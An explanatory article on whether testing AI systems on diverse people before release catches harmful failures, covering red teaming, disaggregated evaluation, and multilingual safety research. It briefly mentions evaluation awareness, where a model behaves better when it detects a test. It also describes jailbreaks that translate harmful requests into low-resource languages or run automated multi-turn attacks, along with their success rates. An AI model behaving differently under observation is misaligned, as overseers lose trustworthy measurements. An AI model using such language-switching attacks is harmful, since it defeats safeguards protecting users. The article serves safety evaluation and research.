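# Testing AI systems on diverse people before release, and whether it prevents harmful failures

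## What testing on diverse people means, and the argument for it

Before releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system, developers usually try it out on people in a pre-deployment test. The participants may be much alike, or they may differ in language, culture, age, health, profession and other respects. Many researchers, and some companies, hold that a varied group will catch harmful failures that a uniform group would miss. They make the same argument for medical devices, face recognition and chatbots.

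Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot in forty countries and must decide whom to test it on. Its own staff are the cheapest choice, but most of them live in one city and write to the chatbot in English. The company can pay more to hire specialists in breaking software, or much more to recruit people in all forty countries, which would also delay the release by some weeks.

Suppose the chatbot misreads times given in Swahili. Swahili speakers traditionally count the hours from about six in the morning, so *saa mbili*, literally "hour two", means eight o'clock, but the chatbot treats it as two o'clock. Someone in Mombasa writes in Swahili that their last insulin injection was at *saa mbili*, asks when the next one is due, and gets a fluent answer that is six hours off. The staff at head office are unlikely ever to type a message like that.

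Universities and companies tend to test on whoever is convenient. The engineering researchers Reid and Gibert (2022) write in *How diversity of test subjects is a technology blind spot* that universities mostly test on students, many companies test on co-workers, and the outsiders companies bring in often come from the majority population.

### Three roles in a test

Some testers use the system for an ordinary purpose while the developer observes, others attack it, and others judge its output.

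The US standards agency NIST (2025) filled all three roles in the pilot of ARIA, a programme for assessing AI applications. In one scenario, which tested a meal planner, NIST asked "field testers" to plan a meal around their own dietary restrictions or preferences. It told attackers to make the application suggest a recipe with a prohibited ingredient or withhold food information the user had requested. Annotators then read the dialogues and judged, among other things, whether the application had broken its rules. The roles can overlap, as when NIST also asked the attackers how many of their own attacks had worked.

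A *tester* is a person who produces the inputs, by ordinary use or by attack. A *rater* is a person who judges whether an output is harmful, whoever prompted it. Recruiting diverse testers does not make the raters diverse. A Swahili speaker may type a sentence that triggers a harmful answer, but if the rater works from a translation that mistranslates the time as "two o'clock", the answer will look sensible.

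In *red teaming*, testers take the attacking role and try to make a system produce harmful behaviour in order to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Cybersecurity teams took up the practice in the 1980s, and AI developers did so much later.

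Red teamers make up their attacks as they go. A *benchmark*, by contrast, is a standard test on a fixed set of tasks, so it is easy to repeat and useful for comparing systems. It can reveal failures only on the kinds of input its designers thought to include. *Reality Check* (2025), a proposal for a new way of evaluating AI, gives this as a reason to involve the public, since people with no training in attacking AI systems can find failures across cultures and languages that expert red teamers would not think to look for.

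What red teamers look for depends on the *threat model*, the list of harms, attacks and settings that the test's designers mean to cover. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting each area of testing from a hypothesis about what the risk is, who would suffer it, and who or what would cause it. If the company's list covers hacking, weapons and hate speech, its red teamers will spend their hours on those, and nobody will be assigned to look for misread clock times.

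*Coverage* is how much of what can go wrong in real use a test can reveal. It is never complete for a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all.

Critics of in-house red teaming say that it misses more problems than it has to. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which describes a public red-teaming exercise, lists their reasons: team members are too alike, they may know too much about the system, and they prioritize the developer's categories of harm over those that users might come up with. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) repeats a harsher complaint, that red teaming without diversity can decline into "security theater".

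### Which differences, and in what proportions

"Diverse" can mean at least four things here. Demographic diversity covers traits such as age, sex, skin tone, disability and income. Linguistic diversity covers languages and dialects, how well people write the language they are using, and whether they mix it with another. Cultural diversity covers customs and norms, including what people find insulting and how they tell the time. Professional diversity covers training and occupation.

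These kinds of diversity overlap, but a group can easily have one without another. Twelve software engineers from twelve countries who all write to the chatbot in English differ in nationality but not in profession or the language they use.

People who call for "diverse testing" can therefore want quite different testers. IBM's *Lack of testing diversity risk for AI* (2024), an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, is mainly about including a broad set of disciplines. Reid and Gibert mean diversity in race, age, gender identity, disability, education, English proficiency and income. Ahmad and colleagues list both kinds of trait and say the choice between them depends on the product. OpenAI gave priority to fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for the language model GPT-4, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it gave more weight to experience with misleading pictures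 and with bias in how images represent people.

How many people to include from each group is a separate decision. A representative sample has each group in the same proportion as the population, so the company must choose which population to represent. According to Bengio and colleagues, in early 2026 over half the people in some countries used AI, while the share across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America was probably below 10%. A sample that mirrored existing users would include few people from the countries the company is about to enter. It would also leave out people who don't use the chatbot but are affected by it, such as the patient of a nurse who consults it. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) notes that AI systems can harm people who don't use them.

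Even a perfectly representative sample has too few people from small groups. Pew Research Center's *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than others* explains that a national sample of 1,000 Americans does not include enough Muslims or Korean Americans for reliable estimates. Larger groups can have the same problem. In one survey, Pew had 291 Hispanic respondents out of 2,254, close to their share of the population, but still wanted more for a detailed analysis.

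The remedy is to give members of the small group a higher chance of selection and correct for it afterwards. If Swahili speakers will make up 2% of the chatbot's users, a representative sample of 1,000 testers would include 20 of them. The company can instead recruit 200 Swahili speakers and 800 other people. When it estimates the chatbot's overall performance, it then counts each Swahili speaker as a tenth of a person and each of the others as about 1.2 people.

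Where the 200 testers come from still matters. Pew Research Center warns that people who volunteer for online surveys tend to be online often and to speak English, and a company that recruited testers through online advertisements would presumably get a similar group.

The extra recruits help little if the company reports only a single average. A *subgroup* is a set of users who share one or more traits, and the *failure rate* is the probability that one use of the system ends in a specified failure. Suppose the failure rate is one conversation in 20 for Swahili speakers and one in 10,000 for everyone else. The average over all users is then about one in 900, which the company might well accept. *Disaggregated evaluation*, or reporting each subgroup's results separately, would show the Swahili speakers' rate of one in 20. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*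 (2026) recommends planning such breakdowns before a trial begins, because average effects can hide harm to subgroups.

All this applies to measuring how often a system fails. A red teamer who only wants to know whether a failure exists needs one person who can trigger it, so the proportions of different groups among the testers hardly matter.

### Four ways to sort failures

How much testers can do about a failure depends on what kind of failure it is. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes risks as high- or low-probability, systemic or localised, long- or short-term, and high- or low-impact. Four similar distinctions suit AI testing.

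According to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, current benchmarks are adequate for assessing frequent harms but fall several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones. How frequent a failure is also depends on whose uses one counts, as the insulin example shows.

A harmful failure can affect one group or people in general. The misreading of *saa mbili* affects people who write Swahili, while a chatbot that invents court cases will mislead lawyers in any country.

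Some harm from a chatbot is visible at once, such as an insult, and some appears slowly. If a lonely user gradually stops seeing friends because the chatbot is easier company, each conversation may contain nothing that a rater would mark as harmful.

Finally, a failure can be correctable or catastrophic. A *catastrophic failure* causes harm so large or irreversible that nobody can correct it afterward. For example, the company cannot take back working instructions for making a pathogen once its system has given them to a user. Its handling of Swahili hours is correctable because it can fix the problem within days of the first complaint, though the fix comes too late for the users who complained. For correctable failures, a developer can add further protection through *staged release*, giving the system to successively larger groups of users while watching for problems.

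The four distinctions are largely independent, so a failure can be rare, slow and confined to one group at once. Diverse testers seem most useful for failures that are common within some group, absent outside it and obvious when they happen.

### The argument in six premises

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the broad claim that people test technology before they use it. The case for diverse testers is narrower. Its conclusion is that testing on diverse people before release prevents harmful failures that testing on a uniform group would have let through. To get there, it needs six premises:

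1. The rates of some harmful failures differ between groups of users.
2. Testers from a group produce the inputs that trigger that group's failures.
3. Someone recognises the failure, and the judgement survives when the developer combines it with other people's.
4. The failure is common enough to appear in the trials that the developer runs.
5. People and system behave in the test as they will after release.
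6. The developer acts on what the testers and raters find.

The conclusion can be doubtful even if each premise is quite likely, because testing prevents a failure only when all the premises hold for it. Among failures that do affect groups unevenly, if each of the remaining five premises holds for four-fifths of the failures that satisfy the one before it, testing prevents about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That could easily justify the expense of testing, though most of these failures would still occur.

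Without premise 1, testing may still work, but the variety of testers adds nothing. If the chatbot muddled clock times for everyone, the staff at head office would find out on the first day. Failure rates can differ because the system handles the same request worse for some people, as when it mishears an accent, or because people make different requests. Professional diversity matters for the second reason. A pharmacist asks about drug interactions that a programmer would not think of, and so runs into errors that could hurt anybody.

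Premise 2 can fail even when a company recruits the right people, because testers may not type what other members of their group would type. Kenyan testers who get their instructions in English, for example, may answer in English and write "8 a.m.", which leaves the defect hidden. The premise can also be unnecessary for catching a particular failure. An engineer who has read about Swahili timekeeping can write the test sentence alone, and the diverse testers then deserve no credit for the catch.

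If a tester types the sentence and gets the wrong answer, nothing follows from that unless premise 3 also holds. People who belong to the group that an output concerns are its *in-group*, and everyone else is the *out-group*. Suppose one in-group rater sees the error and four out-group raters see a polite and fluent reply. If the company goes by majority vote, it will record the conversation as harmless.

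Premise 4 depends on how common the failure is and how many conversations are tested. Ten thousand test conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand. Recruiting more testers from the affected group helps when the failure is common in that group but rare overall. If it is rare in the group too, a few hundred more testers will make little difference.

Premise 5 concerns both the user and the system. A paid tester who spends twenty minutes asking about an imaginary illness is alert and has nothing at stake. The same person using the chatbot a year later may be tired and used to trusting it. The system's behavior can also change after release if it can tell when it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, and behaves better during tests. NIST cautions that risks measured in a laboratory or other controlled setting may differ from those that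 emerge in operation.

The developer then has to decide how to respond to what the testers found. Suppose the report on Swahili hours arrives three days before launch. The company could fix the defect, block questions about medicines in Swahili or postpone the release in East Africa. It could also launch without acting on the report, and the user in Mombasa would get the same wrong answer as if nobody had tested the chatbot. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red teamers identify, but they want a process for ranking the findings, making repairs and checking that the repairs cause no new problems. Without one, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise".

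## Failures confined to people the test left out

Premise 1 is that some harmful failures are more common in some groups of users than in others. The clearest evidence comes from medicine and face recognition, where researchers can check a device's answer against a blood sample or a known identity. Language models are harder to measure, and the evidence about them is much less clear.

### What an average can hide

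Suppose that a share *w* of all conversations with a chatbot come from one subgroup, whose failure rate is *a*, and that everyone else's failure rate is *b*. The average failure rate is then

*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

If the developer releases the chatbot whenever this average is below some limit *L*, the subgroup's own failure rate can be almost as high as *L*/*w*, so the limit protects smaller groups less. With a limit of one failure per 1,000 conversations, a group that accounts for 0.1% of conversations could experience a failure in almost all of its conversations.

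The average failure rate can also fall while one group's rate rises. Say a minority accounts for 5% of conversations and has a failure rate of 2%, compared with 1% for the majority. An update cuts the majority's rate to 0.5% and raises the minority's to 10%. The average falls from 1.05% to 0.975%, so a developer who looks only at the average will ship the update.

If the test includes no one from the minority, it measures only *b*. Running ten times as many conversations with the same kind of people makes the estimate of *b* more precise but gives no information about *a*.

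A developer can report *a* and *b* separately, as in disaggregated evaluation, only if it has a record of each case's group and enough cases from each group. Someone also has to choose the groups, and the obvious choices can be too broad.

### Drug trials and pulse oximeters

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, draws two warnings for AI developers from medicine. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept women who might become pregnant out of most early-phase drug trials. The agency meant this as protection, but it left researchers gathering data on doses and side effects mostly from men. When the FDA reversed the policy, it acknowledged that drugs tested this way had in effect been fitted to middle-aged white men.

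The harm the policy did is hard to estimate. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2001 that eight of the ten prescription drugs withdrawn since 1997 posed greater health risks to women than to men. But doctors had prescribed four of the eight more often to women, which could explain the extra harm from those four even if women's bodies handled the drugs the same way men's did.

Pulse oximeters give clearer evidence because their readings can be checked against direct measurements of blood oxygen. The device shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. According to Gaikwad, manufacturers calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared its readings with arterial blood measurements from hospital patients. When the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92 to 96%, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements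 from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. The rate for both groups combined is about 5.3%, because nearly four-fifths of the measurements came from white patients.

Hospitals had used the technology for decades by then, and Gaikwad notes that other researchers had documented the effect of skin colour in 2005 without prompting a fix. A Black volunteer who merely tried on the device would have noticed nothing wrong, because an inaccurate reading can look normal. Testing on diverse volunteers reveals the error only if someone also checks the readings against blood samples.

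### Face recognition

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made disaggregated evaluation famous in AI. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries to test commercial software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. IBM's system had an error rate of 12.1% overall, 0.3% for lighter-skinned men, and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

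A breakdown by sex alone would have shown an error rate of about 20% for women, and a breakdown by skin colour alone about 22% for darker-skinned people. Both are well below the 34.7% for darker-skinned women, the worst-served group. An evaluator has to think to break the results down by both traits together to find that rate.

In a retest that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published in 2019, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to under 2%, and IBM's had halved.

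Recognising someone is a different task from guessing their sex. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms from most of the industry on recognition, including whether two photographs show the same person. Many of the algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the gap depends more on how developers build and train a system than on any inherent difficulty. The most accurate algorithms tended to have smaller gaps.

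Some systems that police use still have large gaps in error rates between racial groups. In December 2025 the British government published a National Physical Laboratory test of software that searches police photographs. At one setting, searches wrongly produced a match at a rate of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

So premise 1 is plainly true of these technologies. However, NIST found the gaps by running algorithms on millions of existing photographs. The people in the photographs never used the software, attacked it or judged its output. The test needed diverse data, which for face recognition costs much less than diverse testers.

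### What a list of harms leaves out

Chatbots are different because people can type anything. To test one, a developer has to imagine both the requests and the ways an answer could hurt somebody. Gaikwad argues that developers leave groups out at this step. People who write a safety benchmark draw on the harms, laws and institutions they know, which are currently mostly English-language and mostly American or British. Testers who then attack a model with the benchmark won't discover what is missing from that list, however thoroughly they search it. Gaikwad calls the difference between the people a threat model is written for and the people who use the system the "threat-model coverage gap".

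Gaikwad disputes the claim that software is making human red teamers dispensable. On standard benchmarks, automated attackers find more weaknesses than people, faster and for less money. Gaikwad accepts that result but says it measures how well an attacker searches a fixed list.

The precedent is cryptography, where academics spent about two decades judging systems by the strength of the mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that criminals exploited faulty implementations and careless procedures, and almost never broke the mathematics. Researchers working outside the field's usual concerns later showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by timing the computation or measuring how much current it drew. More powerful attacks on the mathematics would not have led to either discovery.

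Gaikwad argues that a test can't measure a harm that nobody included in it, which is close to a truism. Gaikwad also makes the contestable claim that automation can't add missing harms to the test, because noticing them usually takes familiarity with the place where they happen.

Gaikwad ran an experiment on a laptop to see whether a gap still existed in a recent model, Meta's small, downloadable Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experiment used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second small model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad dropped the 25 requests for copyrighted text because Llama could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics, which made it look safer in Yoruba than it was.

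On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English. It gave between five and eight in each of the other languages, or 35 out of 375 in total (9.3%). If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 770 tries (*p* = 0.0013). Most of the unsafe answers were to HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which include a passage of background text. In the other languages, the model answered 24 of 125 such requests unsafely.

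The statistical test treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests in five languages. If a handful of requests account for most of the failures, the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. The labels are also uncertain. Gaikwad points out that the 24% contextual rate in Yoruba is based on six answers that no Yoruba speaker has checked. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of bad translation, mistakes by the judge, limited training data and cultural differences. Gaikwad nonetheless reads the numbers as a lower bound, arguing that properly localised prompts would cause more failures. That may be right, but a judge that mislabels Yoruba answers could make the figure too high or too low.

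More basically, the experiment doesn't match the argument. HarmBench is a developer's list, so translating it shows that known harms slip through in other languages but doesn't test for harms the list omits. The experiment also involved no diverse people. A machine translator and a laptop were enough to find the gap, so people with small budgets can run this kind of test. That slightly weakens the claim that closing the gap takes outside evaluators.

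### Failure rates by language

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and got OpenAI's GPT-4 to comply with 79% of them. Gaikwad cites the difference between that figure and the 9.3% above as a sign that safety training in other languages has improved, and it probably has. But the two figures come from different models and different requests, and Yong and colleagues counted a request as a success if it worked in any of several languages. The highest success rate for a single language was 53%, in Zulu.

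Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, automated whole conversations. An attacking model writes an opening message in English, translation software puts it into the target language, and the model being tested replies. The software translates the reply into English so the attacking model can write the next message, and the exchange continues for five turns. Another model then judges whether any reply was unsafe.

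Averaged over six models, the attacks succeeded in 41% of English conversations, 53% of German ones, 66% of Hindi ones and 71% of Japanese ones. Japanese is a widely used language, although the Llama models among the six did not officially support it. Llama-3.1-70B, however, was slightly safer in Spanish and French than in English.

People often quote this work, as Gaikwad does, for the finding that models are up to 195% more vulnerable in conversations outside English. Much of that increase comes from the conversations being longer. Leaving out the two weakest models, Singhania and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 21% of the time after one message in English. The rate rose to 34% after one message in Japanese (a 62% increase), 36% after five turns in English (71%), and 62% after five turns in Japanese (195%).

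The same experiments help assess two of the weaknesses in Gaikwad's probe. Singhania and colleagues compared human and machine translations of a public set of prompts and found that the first message's success rate differed by less than five percentage points, so machine translation was a tolerable substitute, at least for blunt requests. The judge mattered far more. Llama Guard 3, from the same family as Gaikwad's judge, gave success rates four to five times lower than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did, and a manual review suggested that it missed many unsafe answers. Similar misses may partly explain Gaikwad's success rate of zero for English.

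Many developers add a *guard model*, a separate filter that reads a conversation and decides whether the chatbot's answer breaks the rules. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models in this role. It started from questions that health workers, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written for a Google project with 155 participants. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a set of rules suited to the country and topic, and two other models wrote one dialogue that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate then translated everything into African languages.

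They measured performance by the F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect filter and falls when a filter misses violations or raises false alarms. The 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97 when everything was in English, 85 when the dialogue was in an African language and the rules were in English, and 78 when both were in an African language. The 120-billion-parameter version fell from 95 to 52. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, scored slightly higher in the African languages than in English, but only because its English score was low, at 58.

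A developer who looked only at the English scores would clearly be too optimistic, but it is uncertain by how much, because the experts wrote the seed questions but not the dialogues, and some of the drop may come from translation errors. For each of four languages, a single native speaker checked 20 examples. For the others, Abdullahi and colleagues relied on an automated quality score, and they removed Tumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, because its translations scored close to zero. Removing it was reasonable, since garbled text can't test a filter, but it meant that even a benchmark designed to include such languages left out the speakers whom translation software serves worst.

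National AI safety institutes have used native speakers to judge AI models' answers. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe how institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and Canada tested two downloadable models in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and each judged the answers in its own languages.

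The models did slightly better in English overall, with the other languages no more than about 10 to 15% behind. The jailbreaking prompts produced the worst results. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, English trailed the best other language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

The institutes also compared their judgements with an automated judge's. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first account of the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), reports that the automated results looked fairly comparable across languages until human experts reviewed them. The disagreement rate reached 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Typically the model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway,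 and the automated judge had taken the warning at face value. The figures from Gaikwad and from Singhania and colleagues also depend on automated judges, which is a reason to be wary of them.

A later joint exercise tested agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Only one of the two models did best in English, and no consistent pattern by language appeared across the types of risk. Each model was run once on 156 tasks per language, so a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. The pass rates also mix safety with competence, since an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by misusing the tools. The exercise is therefore weak evidence for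 or against an English advantage, though a large and general one should have been easier to see.

### Weak language or unfamiliar culture

The chatbot that misreads *saa mbili* may have poor Swahili in general. If so, almost any Swahili conversation would expose the weakness, and more Swahili training text would probably fix it. Or its Swahili may be excellent, but it doesn't apply the local way of counting hours. A tester could then chat with it in Swahili at length and find nothing unless the conversation turned to the time of day, which none of the categories in the institutes' test would have covered.

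The institutes found failures of the first kind. When they asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was a certain person's father, one answer began describing a film career, switched to English and ended with the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon. A reader could tell that something had gone wrong without knowing anything about Telugu culture.

In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to test for the second kind. Their benchmark covers ten countries, each with one language. The first part has 450 adversarial prompts per country, all requests for help with harms set in that country. One South Korean example concerns fraud built on *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a very large deposit instead of monthly rent. The second part has 100 everyday requests per country, each with a hidden cultural mistake, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye, where people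 regard that as disrespectful. Two native speakers per country checked and ranked the candidate prompts.

The first part shows how little an average can convey. The table covers five of the ten leading models that Choi and colleagues tested in early 2026. It gives the percentage of adversarial prompts that drew an unsafe answer from each model.

| Model | United States | Spain | Türkiye | UAE | Average of ten countries |
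|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Grok-4.20 | 3.1 | 48.2 | 31.3 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 50.2 | 33.8 | 63.8 | 47.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 94.0 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 68.7 | 92.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 98.8 |

Tested only on the American prompts, Grok-4.20 would have looked like one of the safest models available. Mistral-Large-3's results did not vary by country, so the American prompts alone would have exposed its problem. Diverse testing seems to matter most for models that are already well defended in at least one country. GPT-5.4 was safer in Türkiye than in the United States, and Llama-4-Maverick was safest in the UAE.

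Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the individual scores matter less than how uneven they are. An automated judge produced the scores, and it agreed with human annotators on 83% of a sample of the adversarial answers. Choi and colleagues also built the prompts by keeping attacks that had worked on three other models, which may favour some of the tested models.

The data give little support to the idea that Grok's result came from Spanish harms an American developer had never heard of. Half the topics in the benchmark were the same in every country and half were specific to one. Across the ten models, the country-specific topics produced unsafe answers only slightly more often than the shared ones (45.3% against 44.2%). Choi and colleagues argue that this comparison understates the effect of local context, because even the shared topics mentioned local banks and apps. Still, for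 adversarial prompts, unfamiliar subject matter does not seem to be the main problem.

In the cultural part, by contrast, the models noticed the buried mistake in an average of 70% of the American requests and 38% of the Indian ones. Choi and colleagues translated the requests from seven countries into English, and the average recognition rate was 47.5% in both English and the local language. If weak language ability were the main cause, translation should have made a clear difference.

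A lack of knowledge does not fully explain it either. The models identified the problem 83% of the time when the user asked about the sensitive act directly, but only 50% of the time when it was one detail in a longer request. The longer prompts differ in other ways too, but the models often seem to have learned the custom and still fail to mention it. A tester who only quizzed a model on Turkish etiquette would therefore overestimate how well it handles longer requests.

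Many of these mistakes are embarrassing, like recommending chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death. The more serious ones concern local laws, such as those on blasphemy, insulting the monarch or taking photographs. The models did better on laws, at 56%, than on gifts and symbols, at 32%, but that still leaves many users without a warning about something that could get them arrested.

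Choi and colleagues also gave the models a general knowledge exam in each language. Scores ranged only from 84% in Korean to 89% in English. After adjusting for average differences between models and between languages, they found that exam scores had almost no correlation with the success of attacks (−0.03) and a modest one with cultural awareness (0.23). General ability in a language therefore explains at most part of the variation in either. But the benchmark pairs each country with a single language, so it can't separate the effect of the country from that of the language. Choi and colleagues plan to address this by comparing Spain, Mexico and Argentina, which share a language.

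Weak language ability can even make a model look safe. CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, gave unsafe answers to only 8% of the French adversarial prompts, but another 63% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent, and its exam score was worse than random guessing. The same effect led Gaikwad to discard the song lyrics. A developer who counts only harmful answers will conclude that such a model needs no further testing in that language, and may be unprepared for unsafe answers from a later, more fluent version.

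Culture and law also affect whether an answer is a failure. The Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese answers found that a prompt about pirating T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer described a violation in Canada, because copyright in Eliot's work had expired there. Stereotypes also vary by place. According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, Singapore's 2024 red teaming challenge found that race may matter more in Singapore, while religion or geography may matter more elsewhere.

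### What would refute the premise

As worded, premise 1 is only that *some* failure rates differ between groups. This is hard to refute, since the pulse oximeter case alone is enough to establish it. A stronger claim, that models are always less safe outside English, is false because the privacy results and several entries in the table above contradict it.

Gaikwad's version lies between these two and makes testable predictions. One is that the harms English benchmarks miss are concentrated in particular languages and places, so finding them scattered at random would count against it. The agent tests give slight evidence of random scatter, but most of the other tests point to concentration. A decisive test would use prompts that native speakers wrote from scratch, have people from each country judge the answers, and repeat the runs often enough to separate real gaps from noise. If the differences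 between groups then disappeared for a given system, its developer could stop worrying about premise 1 for the harms that the test covered.

A model can fail equally often in two languages but on different prompts. In the institutes' Cantonese test, the models were about as likely to do well in English and badly in Cantonese as the reverse, so the totals matched. Running the English test twice would also produce some mismatches, but the reviewers attributed most of those between English and Cantonese to real differences in content. To the extent that the reviewers are right, testing in a second language finds failures that comparing failure rates would not reveal.

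Gaikwad also predicts that automated attackers working from an English-centred list will find local harms less often than evaluators from the places concerned. *XL-SafetyBench* gives some reason to doubt this. Its country-specific topics, including *jeonse* fraud in South Korea, came from a language model with web search that Choi and colleagues had told to look for harms peculiar to each country. Native speakers then discarded bad candidates and ranked the rest. Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict Gaikwad's prediction, because the model wasn't working from an English-centred list. But at the start, people only had to decide to ask about South Korea.

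## Whether varied testers find different failures

Even if a chatbot fails some groups more often than others, recruiting testers from those groups helps only if they type something the existing testers would not. That is premise 2, and it is hard to check directly because nobody has a complete list of a chatbot's faults to compare with what each tester found. Software engineers have an easier version of this problem because they can plant faults in a program and record which ones each tester misses.

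### When a second tester helps

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) start from the fact that every method of looking for faults is better at finding some than others. The probability that method A misses fault *i* is θ_A(*i*), and the average of θ_A over all the faults is A's overall miss rate.

If a chatbot has two faults, and tester A misses fault 1 with probability 0.1 and fault 2 with probability 0.9, then A misses half the faults on average. Two testers like A both miss fault 1 with probability 0.01 and fault 2 with probability 0.81, which averages 41%. This is higher than the 25% that comes from squaring A's average miss rate (0.5 × 0.5), because the second tester mostly finds fault 1 again and overlooks fault 2 again.

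Tester B has the reverse of A's miss rates, 0.9 for fault 1 and 0.1 for fault 2. B is no better than A on average, but when the two are paired, the probability that both miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%.

Two formulas cover the general case, with E for the average over faults:

E[θ_A²] = E[θ_A]² + Var(θ_A)

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The first formula gives the miss rate for two testers of the same kind. Because a variance can't be negative, they never do better than the naive figure you get by multiplying their separate miss rates, and they do worse whenever some faults are harder for them to find than others. The second formula gives the miss rate for two different testers. The covariance is negative when each tends to catch what the other misses, and the pair then does better than the naive figure. In the example, the covariance is −0.16, which lowers the miss rate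 from 25% to 9%.

Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two A's would do exactly as well as two B's, then one of each does better than either pair. This follows from expanding (θ_A − θ_B)², whose average is positive unless A and B are identical.

The condition matters because a company often has to choose between a second expert and a less skilled person with a different background. Suppose an expert misses fault 1 with probability 0.1 and fault 2 with probability 0.3, while a novice misses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. The novice is better than the expert at finding fault 2, the one the expert misses more often, and the covariance is negative. Yet two experts both miss a fault 5% of the time, while an expert and a novice both miss one 7.5% of the time, because the novice misses far more overall.

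Variety also doesn't help find a fault that is hard for everybody to detect. If every tester misses a third fault with probability 0.99, any two testers will both miss it 98% of the time, however different they are. Over all three faults, the miss rate is then 60% for two A's and 39% for A with B, and most of that 39% comes from the new fault. To find it, the company needs either far more attempts or a method that makes it easier to detect.

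Counting the faults found can be misleading too. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some faults cause many more failures than others, so a method that finds many faults that rarely cause failures may improve reliability only slightly.

They illustrate the model with an earlier experiment on simulated railway signalling programs. Psychologists trained computer science students either to read the code or to run the program and look for errors. After some exclusions, 27 readers and 36 runners each searched two programs, with eight planted faults in each. In the second program, 15% of the readers and 94% of the runners missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the runners missed another.

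From these figures, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how hypothetical pairs would do on that program. Two readers would both miss 25% of the faults, two runners 33%, and one of each 18%. In the first program, the faults that readers tended to miss overlapped slightly with those that runners tended to miss, but a mixed pair would still miss the fewest, 20% against 24% and 28% for the matched pairs. The students did not work in pairs, so Littlewood and colleagues had to assume that partners' chances of missing any given fault are independent.

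This is good evidence for mixing methods, but much weaker evidence for mixing kinds of people, because the participants all studied the same subject and differed only in the training they received in the experiment. Twelve testers from twelve countries who have all taken the same red-teaming course might miss the same faults. So the empirical question for premise 2 is how much a person's background changes what they miss.

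### Can diversity beat ability?

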